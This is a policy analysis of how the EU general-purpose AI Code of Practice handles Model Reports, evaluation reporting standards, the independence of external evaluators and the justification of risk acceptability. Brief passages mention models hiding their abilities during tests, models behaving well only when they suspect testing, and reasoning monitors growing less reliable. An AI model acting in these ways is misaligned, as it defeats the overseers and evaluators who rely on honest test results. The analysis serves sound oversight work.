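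The AI Office has some ways to fill these gaps. Measure 7.3 covers "any information relevant to understanding" the results, which arguably includes sample sizes and error margins. The detailed records under Measure 10.1 should contain more. If it asks enough questions, the AI Office can probably check an individual result. It may still be unable to compare several companies' answers, because each company will have run different tests and kept different records.

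### Official guidance so far

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no official template for Model Reports, although the Commission has issued aids for related duties. The code's Transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025) comes with a Model Documentation Form, but that form is not meant for evaluations of systemic risk. The chapter leaves the extra documentation for models with systemic risk to Measure 10.1. The Commission also has a template for reporting serious incidents, according to a briefing by the law firm act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The study of Commitment 8 that the Commission published in October 2026 includes a detailed checklist for one of that Commitment's Measures.

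A common format could also emerge from the Signatory Taskforce, where signatories discuss the code with the AI Office. The taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, covered other topics. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* lists them as monitoring after release, copyright, and clauses that let a company relax its standards when competitors release unsafe systems.

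METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, released a free Framework template with a section on conducting rigorous evaluations. A company that used it would describe its general method better, but the results for a particular model belong in the Model Report.

### STREAM, a standard for chemical and biological tests

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is the most detailed candidate for a reporting format. Its eight authors come mostly from METR, Stanford, the biosecurity group SecureBio and GovAI, an AI governance research institute. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies.

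The standard was written because developers' public reports often leave out basic facts about their tests. It cites OpenAI's report on its o3 model as an example. OpenAI took ProtocolQA, a published multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures, and made the questions open-ended. This made the test harder and more realistic, but a reader who compared the score with results on the published version would be misled unless the report explained the change.

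STREAM covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. It offers only preliminary guidance on human uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform with a model's help. It gives developers worked examples and a three-page template, and outsiders can use the same criteria to grade a report. STREAM suggests that extending the standard to fields such as cybersecurity would be fairly simple.

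Several of its criteria go beyond what the code lists for a Model Report:

| Matter | Code | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the test | A description of the tests and tasks | The number of items |
| Meaning of the score | No requirement for individual tests | The results that would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, if any |
| Human graders | A description of the scoring | Who the graders were, how they worked and how far they agreed |
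| Automated graders | A description of the scoring | Which model did the grading, and whether the developer checked it against people or other automated graders |
| Uncertainty | Not listed | Uncertainty measures and the number of runs |
| No human baseline | Allowed where a baseline is not "applicable" | The reason, and another point of comparison |
| Grounds for changing the conclusion | Foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail | Evidence that would falsify the conclusion, and whether the developer registered these conditions in advance |
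| Time for interpretation | Not listed | How long staff had to interpret the results before release |
| Disagreements | Not listed | Notable disagreements about what the results mean |

The criterion on uncertainty would fix the first problem with the invented hacking test, where the score was given as "55%" without the wide range around it. The criterion on what a score means is at least as useful, because a company that interprets a score only after seeing it can call almost any number reassuring. Risk tiers limit this freedom, but a tier can describe an ability, such as automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", without specifying what test score would demonstrate it.

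STREAM also addresses the unclear scope of "where applicable" by requiring a developer without a human baseline to explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible.

The code is stricter than STREAM in other respects. STREAM requires one example of a test item and response, whereas the code requires signatories to supply at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. They must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk with the model fully elicited. A company that completed the STREAM template would therefore still need to add information to its Model Report.

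STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could meet every criterion by accurately describing a bad test. A high STREAM grade is therefore not evidence that a model is safe, though the description would still help the AI Office see that the test was bad.

### Two general-purpose formats

Two other proposals have similar names and apply to evaluations of all kinds. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers on evaluation reporting and proposes a short summary sheet. For each ability, the sheet lists a benchmark, a metric, a score and how the tester prompted the model. For models with systemic risk, it would also include evidence from the evaluations that Article 55 requires.

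The EvalCard, a short table for reporting evaluations, was tried on three models. On the card for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model, the metric is missing for six of the eleven capability benchmarks, and the safety section is empty. The table format makes such gaps obvious. But an EvalCard is too brief to replace the descriptions in a Model Report, and works better as a summary at the front of one.

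*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that assembles records from existing databases. Anka Reuel was a vice-chair for the code's safety chapter. The system records which benchmark, which part of it and which scoring rule produced each score. Developers don't have to complete every field, since even a partial record allows some comparison.

The team applied the system to about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. For 98.2% of the pairings of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half of the cases. No one outside the AI Office and the companies knows whether the confidential Model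 Reports are more complete than these public results. Still, the differences between organisations' scores are a reason not to compare two companies' results just because the tests have the same name.

### GovAI on biological risk

GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, concludes that current requirements under the Act give companies considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks, document them and explain them to the AI Office. Companies' methods, baselines and reporting formats differ, which makes their evaluations hard to compare. This finding probably rests mainly on what companies have published.

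The study makes nine recommendations and names five priority areas. Two of these directly concern what companies report about their tests: companies should report biological uplift in a standard format, as well as how well their safeguards work and withstand attempted misuse.

Uplift results are hard to compare unless companies report them in the same format. Suppose that the share of participants who complete a laboratory task rises from 10% without the model to 25% with it in one company's study, and from 40% to 60% in another's. The first model has the larger effect as a ratio (2.5 times against 1.5), but the second has the larger effect in percentage points (20 against 15). If each company chose the measure that made its model look less helpful, the AI Office would see "15 points" and "1.5 times", which it could not compare. Requiring companies to report the success rates with and without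 the model would prevent this. The studies might still differ in other ways, such as testing students in one and trained biologists in the other.

Standardizing reports on safeguards will take longer. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (June 2026) found no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective or to compare them across models. Companies could already describe their tests under common headings, but a common score would require agreement on what counts as a strong attack.

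A third priority area affects which model version the results should describe. GovAI wants companies to evaluate the risks of "trusted access" programmes, in which vetted users may get abilities that ordinary customers don't have. A report that covers only the standard version would reveal little about what a biologist in such a programme can do. Signatories must already list the versions they offer and compare scores across them, so the code gives the AI Office a basis for asking about trusted access versions.

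### Should the format be fixed?

The code itself contains much of the case for leaving the details to companies. In it, Samwald and colleagues ask for proportionate detail, describe finding the most effective safety methods as "an evolving challenge", and want to reward companies that find more efficient ways to achieve the same safety. A reporting form designed for question sets would be a poor fit for a test in which a model works for hours on a single task. Martino Lena wants more disclosure but considers it overly optimistic to ask regulators for fixed safety standards while the technology moves this fast.

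These are good arguments against prescribing particular tests or pass marks, but weaker ones against a fixed set of questions about whatever tests a company chooses. The number of tasks, the number of attempts, the model version and the margin of error matter as much in a test of long autonomous work as in a quiz. If a question doesn't apply, the company can say so and explain why. To keep the work proportionate, companies could answer a few core questions for every evaluation and the rest only for evaluations on which their conclusions depend.

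Security is a more serious concern for public reports than for Model Reports. Details of a biological test might help someone misuse a model, so *STREAM (ChemBio)* lets developers withhold them from the public, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. The AI Office is already entitled to nearly unredacted Model Reports. Error margins and counts of attempts are harmless, and although a common layout might make stolen files slightly easier to use, the dangerous part would be the samples and trajectories, which the code requires anyway.

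Another objection to a template is the burden on companies. Reuel and colleagues note that forms often duplicate work and that developers have been slow to adopt them, so their own system fills in what it can automatically. But that system has to work for thousands of models, while the safety chapter's drafters, in a statement listed under *AI Act Documents*, assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have duties for systemic risk. These companies already have to write the reports, and a template could save them from guessing what the AI Office wants.

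The main advantage of a fixed format is that it makes omissions easy to see. Readers are more likely to notice an empty box next to "margin of error" than a missing sentence in a long report. The CONSORT guidelines for reporting clinical trials are a precedent in medicine, and STREAM cites them as a model.

Identical boxes can also make different things look alike. Two companies might both enter "55%" for hacking, although one used much easier tasks. A common metric would make this problem worse. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) describes what such a metric could look like. It converts the results of many different tests to a scale from 0 to 4, with an uncertainty interval for each score. If a system takes unsafe actions in at least 20% of cases, its safety score is 0 whatever its other results. Someone has to choose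 such cut-offs, and the framework still needs testing in practice. Companies would also have a reason to train their models to score well on the metric. STREAM notes that developers have sometimes tried several variants of a model to do well on particular benchmarks.

On balance, the arguments favour requiring companies to report a short list of facts about each evaluation, while leaving the choice of tests to them, over requiring a common score. To get comparable scores, the AI Office would do better to run the same test on every model itself, and it has started to prepare for this. SecureBio (2026) says the AI Office chose SecureBio to develop biological threat evaluations, as part of a consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI that also includes GovAI. SecureBio and GovAI therefore have a stake in how the EU evaluates biological risk, and people from both helped to write STREAM.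 Official tests would cover only some risks, though, and would understate a model's abilities if the AI Office were worse at elicitation than the company.

As an alternative to both a fixed format and free choice, Martino Lena proposes a public list, owned by the AI Office, of the points at which companies make judgements that science alone can't settle, such as how to count refusals. Each company would state what it decided at each point and why, but could make its own choice. The AI Office could then see which companies are consistent outliers. This would help with a weakness that STREAM only partly addresses, because the AI Office, not the company, would determine which decisions need explaining.

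Martino Lena would introduce the list in the next revision of the code, but the AI Office could act sooner on the basic facts. It could issue guidance that sample sizes, numbers of attempts, treatment of refusals and error margins count as information "relevant to understanding" the results. Signatories have accepted that the chapter "is to be interpreted in conjunction and in accordance with" the AI Office's guidance on the Act. Such guidance would interpret words already in Measure 7.3, whereas a compulsory common metric would probably require a change to the code. Signatories may also be able to rely on international standards that cover the chapter's provisions, so a successor to STREAM could become an accepted way of reporting if a standards body adopted it.

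## Reporting on independent external evaluators

A company that designs, runs and scores its own tests has an interest in the results. Appendix 3.5 therefore requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test the model as well. Commitment 7 requires signatories to tell the AI Office who the evaluators were, what they were given to work with, and what difference they made.

### When outsiders must test the model

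Adequately qualified independent external evaluators must test the model alongside the company's own staff, unless one of two exceptions applies:

- The model is similarly safe or safer, which roughly means that it is no riskier than an earlier model whose risk counts as acceptable.
- The company could not appoint a qualified evaluator, although it searched early and promptly notified the evaluators it had identified. As an example of such a search, Samwald and colleagues give a public call that stays open for 20 business days.

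A company that relies on the second exception may still release its model, but it must account for the extra uncertainty from having no external evaluation when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

The code doesn't define "early", but a call of 20 business days followed by 20 business days of testing, which the code treats as a reasonable time, takes at least eight weeks, plus time to negotiate a contract. A company that opens its call a month before launch therefore has no time left for testing.

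The code also sets no standard for the terms a company offers evaluators. A company that offered low pay, one week of access and a ban on publishing would probably attract nobody suitable, and could then report that its search had failed. The AI Office can only detect this if it knows the terms, so a convincing justification would include them, along with the dates of the search, the number of applicants and the reasons for rejecting each one.

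An adequately qualified evaluator must have significant expertise in the risk concerned, experience of testing models, and suitable information security. If it needs confidential business information, it must also have agreed to protect that information. Smaller companies that struggle to meet the requirement may ask the AI Office for support or resources.

### What the company must report

The reporting duties are spread over three Measures:

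| What the Model Report must contain | Measure | When |
|---|---|---|
| Any available reports from the outside evaluators | 7.4(1) | If outsiders tested the model |
| An explanation of why the company chose the evaluator, based on the qualification criteria | 7.4(3) | If outsiders tested the model |
| A description of the access and other resources the outside evaluators received | 7.3(1)(g) | If outsiders tested the model |
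| Whether and how the evaluators' input informed the decision to proceed | 7.2(3) | If outsiders tested the model |
| A justification showing which exception applied | 7.4(2) | If no outsider tested the model |
| A description of the access and other resources the company's own evaluation teams received | 7.3(1)(g) | Always |

Measure 7.4 also covers available reports from outside security reviews, which examine how well the company protects the model from theft.

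The word "available" weakens the first item, because the code does not require an evaluator to write a report or to finish one before the launch. A company whose evaluator delivered its findings in a video call might have no document to attach. It would still have to report the results, because the duty to supply "all results of model evaluations" relevant to a systemic risk is not limited to tests by the company's own staff.

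Companies must supply at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, which is harder when the evaluator is external. They must not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an external evaluator's test runs without the evaluator's express permission, so either the evaluator has to provide the samples or the company has to get permission to collect them. Agreeing on this by contract before testing starts would avoid a gap in the report.

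A larger omission is independence. The company must explain its choice of evaluator "based on the qualification criteria", which cover only expertise, security and confidentiality. A company could describe an evaluator's excellent record in virology without disclosing that it provides most of the evaluator's income. Appendix 3.5 still requires the evaluator to be independent, but the AI Office might have to ask for the evidence.

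A company might also hire a specialist for cyberattacks and nobody for biological weapons, loss of control or manipulation. It would be safer for the company to justify each of the three gaps. Appendix 3.5 requires outside tests "with regards to the systemic risk", which suggests a separate assessment for each risk, and an expert in network intrusion is not adequately qualified to assess a model's help with pathogens. On a weaker, literal reading, Measure 7.4(2) requires a justification only if "no independent external evaluator was involved", so hiring one specialist would remove the duty to explain the other gaps.

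For the item on the decision to proceed, an answer like "We carefully considered the external findings" gives the AI Office almost no information because it doesn't explain how the findings affected the decision. A useful answer would be, for example, that the evaluator found a way around the cyber filter on 3 November, that the company postponed the launch by six days to repair it, and that it rejected the evaluator's second recommendation because of the cost. A company may also answer that the external findings changed nothing, since the code requires it to report the influence of outsiders but not to follow their advice.

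### Access, information, time and computing power

An outside test is only as good as the conditions under which it takes place. Appendix 3.4 sets those conditions for the company's own teams, and Appendix 3.5 extends them to outsiders. Evaluators must receive:

- **Adequate access to the model.** Where appropriate, this includes its written reasoning, its raw outputs before they become text, and its activations and gradients, which are internal values that researchers use to study how a model arrives at an answer. It also includes the version with the fewest safeguards.
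- **Information.** Depending on the risk and the method, evaluators may need the system prompt, relevant training data, test sets and the results of earlier evaluations.
- **Time.** Evaluators need enough of it to design or adapt a test, remove its faults, run it and analyse the results. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods.
- **Computing power, staff and engineering support.** The budget must allow for long runs and repeats. Engineers must be able to find software bugs and refusals that would make the model look weaker than it is. For staffing, the company may rely on an outside evaluator's own assurance that it has enough people.

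"Adequate" and "as appropriate" are open to interpretation, and the 20 days are an example, so a shorter test of a simple question could comply. But a company that gives external evaluators five days for a new and complicated test would have to explain why its case is unusual.

The report must describe the resources of both the company's own team and the outside evaluators, so the AI Office can compare them. Suppose that in the invented hacking test, where the model solved 22 tasks without safeguards and 2 with them, the company's team had both versions and an outside evaluator had only the release version, with safeguards. The evaluator would probably also report a score of about 2. That score would mainly show that the safeguards work against someone who isn't trying hard to get past them, but it would look like independent confirmation that the model is bad at hacking.

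Such restricted access seems to be normal. The Future of Life Institute (2026) cites academic work finding that companies typically limit outside evaluators to "black-box" access, which lets them send the model inputs and read its outputs but not examine its activations, gradients or weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). This finding is about general practice, not the confidential Model Reports. If it also holds for signatories' outside tests, their reports should contain many explanations of why deeper access was not appropriate.

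Security is the most likely explanation. People with access to unreleased model weights could steal them, so Appendix 3.5 keeps the company's duty to run background checks on employees and contractors who may get such access. The risk of theft is a reason to vet evaluators or have them work on the company's premises, but it is a weak reason to withhold a version without safeguards, because the company can offer that version through an interface without handing over the weights.

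### Protection for evaluators

The company selects the evaluator, controls its access and often pays it. The code has several rules to stop the company from using this position to influence what the AI Office learns.

The company attaches available evaluator reports only to the extent that doing so respects existing confidentiality obligations and leaves evaluators in control of publishing their findings. Attaching a report does not mean the company endorses it. These provisions protect evaluators from having their work published against their will, but they are less help to an evaluator that wants to publish and has signed a strict non-disclosure agreement, because the code respects existing agreements and does not limit their scope.

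The rule against storing or analysing test runs protects the test. If a company could read an outside evaluator's questions, it could train the model to handle them, and the next test would no longer be a reliable measure of the model.

The evaluator can also describe its access and resources directly to the AI Office when the company submits its Model Report. This description replaces the company's own. An evaluator that asked for the version without safeguards and did not receive it could then tell the AI Office. But the company chooses whether to use this route, and the code provides no similar route for the evaluator's findings.

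Measure 3.5 gives stronger protection to evaluators who examine a model after its release. Unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the code, companies must publish their criteria for selecting evaluators and give an adequate number of them free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Companies may not retaliate against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing their findings, provided the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not deliberately endangering the public. A company may delay publication for at most 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary.

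Appendix 3.5 has no such ban on retaliation or time limit for the tests used for the Model Report. An evaluator hired before launch has to get these protections written into its contract.

### What independence means

The glossary defines an independent external evaluator as a person or organisation with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company that signed the code, its subsidiaries or its associates. The evaluator must also reach its conclusions free from the signatory's control, with contractual safeguards and suitable conflict-of-interest policies in place for this purpose.

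Dependence is a matter of degree, and the definition sets no threshold. This matters most for an evaluator that the company pays. A fee of €300,000 is 3% of the income of an evaluator that earns €10 million a year, but 60% of the income of one that earns €500,000. The larger evaluator can afford to lose the customer, but the smaller one probably can't. Payment alone cannot disqualify an evaluator, because the code itself tells signatories to provide evaluators with computing budgets and other resources.

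The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets similar but more precise conditions for independence. It accepts payment in principle but rules out any reward that depends on the findings. It also rules out evaluators that AI companies own or govern, or that do other significant business with them. The last condition would exclude an evaluator that earned little from testing a company's model but a great deal from selling the company training data. Markus Anderljung, one of the code's vice-chairs, signed the letter in a personal capacity.

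An evaluator funded by an investor in a rival company counts as independent under the code, at least as worded, because the definition covers only dependence on the signatory. Any bias the evaluator had would be towards alarming findings. The signatory would also have good reason to worry about its trade secrets, and could refuse to appoint the evaluator on that ground because protecting confidential information is one of the qualification criteria.

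The same investor might also own a large part of the signatory. Whether the evaluator would then be independent depends partly on the meaning of "associates", which the glossary does not define. In accounting, a company's associates are businesses over which it has significant influence, usually through a stake of at least 20%. This meaning covers firms the signatory has invested in, but not the signatory's own shareholders. Under this meaning, an evaluator could satisfy the first half of the definition even if it owed its existence to someone who would profit from a smooth launch. The requirement of a suitable conflict-of-interest policy is a better basis for objecting to such an evaluator.

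A government institute, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, easily qualifies as independent in its funding and management, but it has other weaknesses. Its government may want the country's AI companies to succeed, though this interest does not count as dependence on the signatory. Many institutes also test models under voluntary arrangements, so they need the company's goodwill for access. If that counted as "operational dependence", almost no evaluator would qualify as independent, because every external evaluator needs the company to provide access before release.

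The last case is a firm founded by a former employee of the AI company. Past employment alone does not make the firm dependent on the company, and the code has no cooling-off period. But if the founder left two months ago with shares in the company worth more than the new firm, the founder's wealth depends on the model's launch even if the firm's income does not. Checking only the firm's accounts would miss the purpose of the rule, because the founder can influence what the firm concludes. To address this, the firm could keep the founder out of the test, or the founder could sell the shares.

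Draft EU rules for independent experts, whom the Commission may appoint to test models on its behalf, offer some guidance. According to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, the Commission would have to consider shared ownership, governance, management, personnel, resources and contractual relationships when judging these experts, who would have to stay independent throughout their appointment. These factors do not bind signatories, but a company that checked its evaluator against each of them would notice most of the problems above.

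### The AI Office's scoring proposal

The AI Office is developing a system that would score outside evaluators on qualification and independence. It presented a proposal at an online workshop on 15 July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published in June, the AI Office wanted people with experience of high-quality evaluations, a strong record of published work on how to govern them, or both. It selected 20 organisations, and experts from 19 took part.

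The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the AI Office's account of 21 October 2026, reports positive feedback, questions and concerns. Participants suggested clarifying the scoring system and made suggestions about the criteria for financial and management independence. These parts of the definition decide the hard cases. The AI Office replied during the workshop and in a written report, which gives its current views and allows for changes as the field develops.

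A score suits the problem better than a yes or no, since an evaluator that gets 3% of its income from a company is more independent than one that gets 60%. The AI Office still has to decide which scores are good enough. If a company relies on an evaluator whose score is too low, and neither exception applies, it has not met the requirement of Appendix 3.5.

A strict threshold would disqualify more evaluators, so companies could more often truthfully report that they found none. The AI Office would then receive no outside test instead of an imperfect one. But a lenient threshold would let companies present friendly evaluators as independent. The AI Office could reduce this trade-off by accepting a middling score if the company disclosed the weakness and accounted for it in its risk assessment, much as companies must when they have no outside evaluator.

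It is also unclear how much of the system companies and the public will see. The AI Office said it aimed to develop and communicate "(parts of)" it. There is a case for holding some of it back, because evaluators might adapt their paperwork to a published formula without becoming more independent. But companies need to know before they sign a contract whether the AI Office is likely to accept their choice of evaluator.

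The next workshop, planned for January 2027, will cover embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. In its invitation of 27 November 2026, the European Commission treats the criteria from July as a baseline and asks what else embedded evaluators would need. It asks, among other things, who should grade them, whether public grades would help, how to count experience that confidentiality agreements keep secret, and whether to require cooling-off periods. It also asks on what grounds a company may redact or delay an evaluator's report, a matter the code leaves largely to contracts.

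Some proposals would give companies less control over the choice of evaluator. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025), a paper on giving evaluators deeper access safely, recommends that national authorities certify or accredit them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. It proposes an independent body to handle both accreditation and funding. With accreditation alone, a company could still pick the most lenient accredited evaluator. Separate funding would address evaluators' fear of losing a customer.

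### Are there enough evaluators?

External evaluations could occupy roughly 11 teams all year. This assumes that ten providers (the midpoint of the drafters' estimate) each release three models a year, and that external evaluators test every model for the four compulsory risks. That makes 120 tests, which would take 2,400 business days at 20 days each. The exception for similarly safe models would reduce the number of tests, and more frequent releases would increase it.

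The supply of external evaluators does not look hopelessly small by comparison. The AI Office found 20 suitable organisations for its workshop, although some may have qualified through their writing on governance rather than through testing. People from several evaluation organisations, including METR, SecureBio, Transluce and FAR.AI, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter. The Forum also reports early adoption of AEF-1, a standard for the terms on which evaluators work.

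Even if there are enough evaluators overall, there may be too few for a particular risk or at a particular time. A field with plenty of hacking specialists may have few people who can test for harmful manipulation. Launches also come in clusters. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. If each model had needed outside tests for all four risks, evaluators would have had to carry out 12 tests in the same few weeks. Embedded evaluations would add to the pressure because they keep experienced people busy for longer.

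Those September launches also showed that an evaluator with the staff and skills for a test may still not get access to the model. Britain's AI Security Institute has typically tested new models before release. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited a *Politico* report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their new models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told *Politico* that this was the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had responded to a request for confirmation when the article appeared.

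The reported request concerned the order of testing and was not a permanent ban. But an evaluator that must wait until after the launch cannot inform the decision to launch, which is the subject of Measure 7.2(3). A signatory that lost the institute this way would not automatically qualify for the exception, because it would still have to look for another evaluator. The US authorities' own test might count as an independent external evaluation if they had the necessary expertise and access. The AI Office might still learn little from it, because signatories may redact what national security law requires them to keep secret.

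The AI Office can fill some gaps with its own tests. The draft rules that Digital Watch described cover every level of access that a company gives its own employees, and would let the Commission require a company to switch off logging that could track the Commission's work. That is more than most outside evaluators get. But the AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff in late July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). For biological threats, it has turned to a consortium that includes FAR.AI and SecureBio, so it draws on the same small pool of specialists as the companies.

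## Justifying the conclusion that the risks are acceptable

Test results alone don't tell a regulator whether a company was right to release its model. Measure 7.2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* therefore requires the Model Report to contain an argument as well:

- "a detailed justification" for why the systemic risks are acceptable, including details of the safety margins (the allowances the company has made for error and change);
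- the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold;
- a description of how the company decided to proceed, including whether outsiders influenced the decision.

The justification is the only item in Commitment 7 that has to be "detailed". The company itself decides whether the risks are acceptable, and it does not need the AI Office's approval to launch, so the Office may not find weak points in the argument until the model is on the market.

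### Tiers, risk models and estimates

The company justifies its conclusion using criteria it set in its Framework. Under Measure 4.1, the main criteria are systemic risk tiers, which are levels of danger defined by what a model can do. A company may also define a tier partly by the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk, but every tier must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. The Framework must explain how the company will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why using them this way keeps the risks acceptable.

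Reaching a tier usually means that the company needs stronger safeguards, but it does not automatically make the risk unacceptable. The Framework has to describe these safeguards in advance, though only at a "high level". GovAI recommends that companies link each capability threshold to a named response. Without one, a promise of "enhanced protections" could refer to almost any measure.

Companies can also change their tiers. If a model scored 52% on a test and the tier was at 50%, the company could raise the tier to 60%. It would have to record how and why in the Framework's changelog, which the AI Office would see. This rule is useful because, without a changelog, outsiders struggle to tell weakened commitments from sensible adaptation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had weakened their published commitments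 over time without a clear justification.

To decide where to set a tier, a company needs an account of how the model could lead to harm. Measure 3.3 calls this risk modelling and requires state-of-the-art methods. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), whose first author was a vice-chair for the code, gives a simple example. Criminals with moderate resources use AI to collect the email addresses of small businesses, write malware and compose convincing phishing messages. Each step takes less skill and time with AI, so attacks become more frequent and succeed more often. More elaborate risk models split a scenario into steps, estimate how it would unfold without AI, and use test results to estimate how much the AI changes each step.

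Measure 3.4 lets the company express the resulting estimate in labels alone, such as "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high".

Labels can hide large changes in risk. Suppose 100 criminal groups each attack ten hospitals a year, and every successful attack costs €5 million. If a model raises the success rate from 2% to 5%, the number of successful attacks rises from 20 to 50, and the yearly damage rises from €100 million to €250 million. A company could reasonably use the labels "likely" and "high" in both cases.

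There are still good reasons to allow labels. Nobody has data on past cases of humans losing control of an advanced AI model, so a precise percentage would suggest knowledge the company doesn't have. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can create a false sense of precision, and note that companies lack specific guidance on how to present their estimates. But a label is informative only if the company defines it, because no later event can show that an undefined label such as "moderate" was wrong.

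The code also sets no maximum level of risk, as regulators in other industries do. As Ziosi and colleagues point out, the US aviation regulator limits the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

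Measure 4.1 requires each individual risk and the overall risk to be acceptable. A company therefore cannot offset a high biological risk with excellent protection against hacking. The overall risk can be too high even if each individual risk is acceptable. If four independent risks each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster is almost 8%. A company can't do this calculation if it has only rated each risk as "low" without estimating its probability. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' frameworks often don't explain how to combine several risks into an overall judgement.

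### Four premises behind the conclusion

For a risk such as cyberattacks, a typical justification depends on four claims:

1. The tests measured what the model can do.
2. The tier marks the point at which the model becomes dangerous.
3. The safety margin covers the likely errors.
4. The safeguards hold.

How much each claim matters depends on the model's abilities. If they are far below the tier, the company hardly needs to rely on safeguards. Once the model has reached the tier, the argument that the risks are acceptable relies mostly on the safeguards.

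**The tests measured what the model can do.** The evidence for this premise is the test results, the descriptions of methods and elicitation, and the sample outputs. The premise fails if the model hid its abilities, the testers gave it poor tools, or the tests missed a skill that matters. For example, a model that solves few network intrusion tasks might still be very good at tricking hospital staff into revealing their passwords. The AI Office can look for missed skills by comparing the list of tests with the steps in the company's risk scenarios, because the company is relying on an assumption at any step it didn't test.

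**The tier marks the point at which the model becomes dangerous.** This is probably the hardest premise to support. To check it, the AI Office has to combine the Framework's justification of the tiers with the risk modelling results in the Model Report. Ziosi and colleagues observe that capability thresholds stand in for risk and often neglect outside factors, such as who the attackers are and what they want. The number of attempts also matters. If a model succeeds in 38% of attacks, a group that uses it against ten similar and independent targets has a 99% chance of breaking into at least one. A tier set at a 50% success rate may still be reasonable, for instance because the test tasks are much easier than real attacks, but the company has to give that reason.

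**The safety margin covers the likely errors.** Under Measure 4.1, the margin must take into account changes in the sources of risk, such as a model that becomes more capable after the assessment; flaws in the assessment, such as under-elicitation; and safeguards that may stop working. A margin can be too small, or it can cover only some of these problems. The code mentions the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", so a company's record is relevant. If its last three models each gained eight points within months of their launch, a margin of five points needs a good explanation. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often leave out safety margins.

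**The safeguards hold.** The company must describe its protection against theft and all its safety mitigations, including their limitations. Its tests should show how well the mitigations withstand attacks. New jailbreaks are the obvious threat to this premise, but a safeguard can also weaken as models change. Martino Lena gives an example from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reported that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. It released the model anyway and treated the model's alignment (its tendency to behave as intended) as the main safeguard. If a company made that argument in a Model Report, the AI Office would need strong evidence that the model also behaves well when it doesn't suspect it is being tested.

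### A score just under the ceiling

Suppose a company sets a tier at 50% success on a hacking test, with a safety margin of ten points. If a model scores 40% or higher, the company must add stronger safeguards before release. The new model, fully elicited, scores 38%, with a 95% confidence interval of 34% to 42%, based on about 570 independent tasks.

The score passes and the upper end of the interval does not. The code doesn't say which one decides.

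The company could argue for using the score itself rather than the upper end of its range. The margin already has to allow for the limitations of the assessment, including chance error, so using the upper end as well would count that error twice.

The argument for using the upper end is that it rewards careful testing. Suppose the company had used only 40 tasks and the model had solved 15 of them, or 37.5%. The interval would then run from about 24% to 53%, so the model might well have reached the tier. Counting the upper end gives the company a reason to run more tasks, whereas counting only the score treats this small test as equal to the large one. The code's recitals also refer to the precautionary principle, particularly where scientific data do not allow a complete assessment.

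Either rule can work if the company is clear about what its ten points are for. On a test of 570 tasks, chance alone could hardly make a model with a true success rate of 50% score 38%. Systematic errors are the bigger worry. Suppose the company's previous model gained six points in the six months after release, as users built better tools for it, and outside evaluators got three points more out of the new model than the company's staff did. Chance error could add four points:

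| Source of error | Points |
|---|---|
| Better tools after release | 6 |
| Under-elicitation by the company's staff | 3 |
| Chance error | 4 |
| Total | 13 |

The model could then reach 51%, which is above the tier. A margin based on these figures would be 13 points, which would put the ceiling at 37%, and the model would fail on its score alone. If the company compares the upper end of the interval with the ceiling instead, it can leave chance error out of the margin. The ceiling is then 41%, and the model still fails because the upper end is 42%.

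The errors are unlikely to all be this large at once, so the company might argue for a smaller total. But the AI Office can judge that argument only if the report breaks the margin down in this way. Stating only that the company "applied a margin of ten points" would not satisfy the requirement to give details.

The company should also choose between the two rules before seeing the result. Measure 4.1 requires it to describe in its Framework how it will use its tiers, and that description is incomplete unless it specifies which figure the company will compare with the ceiling.

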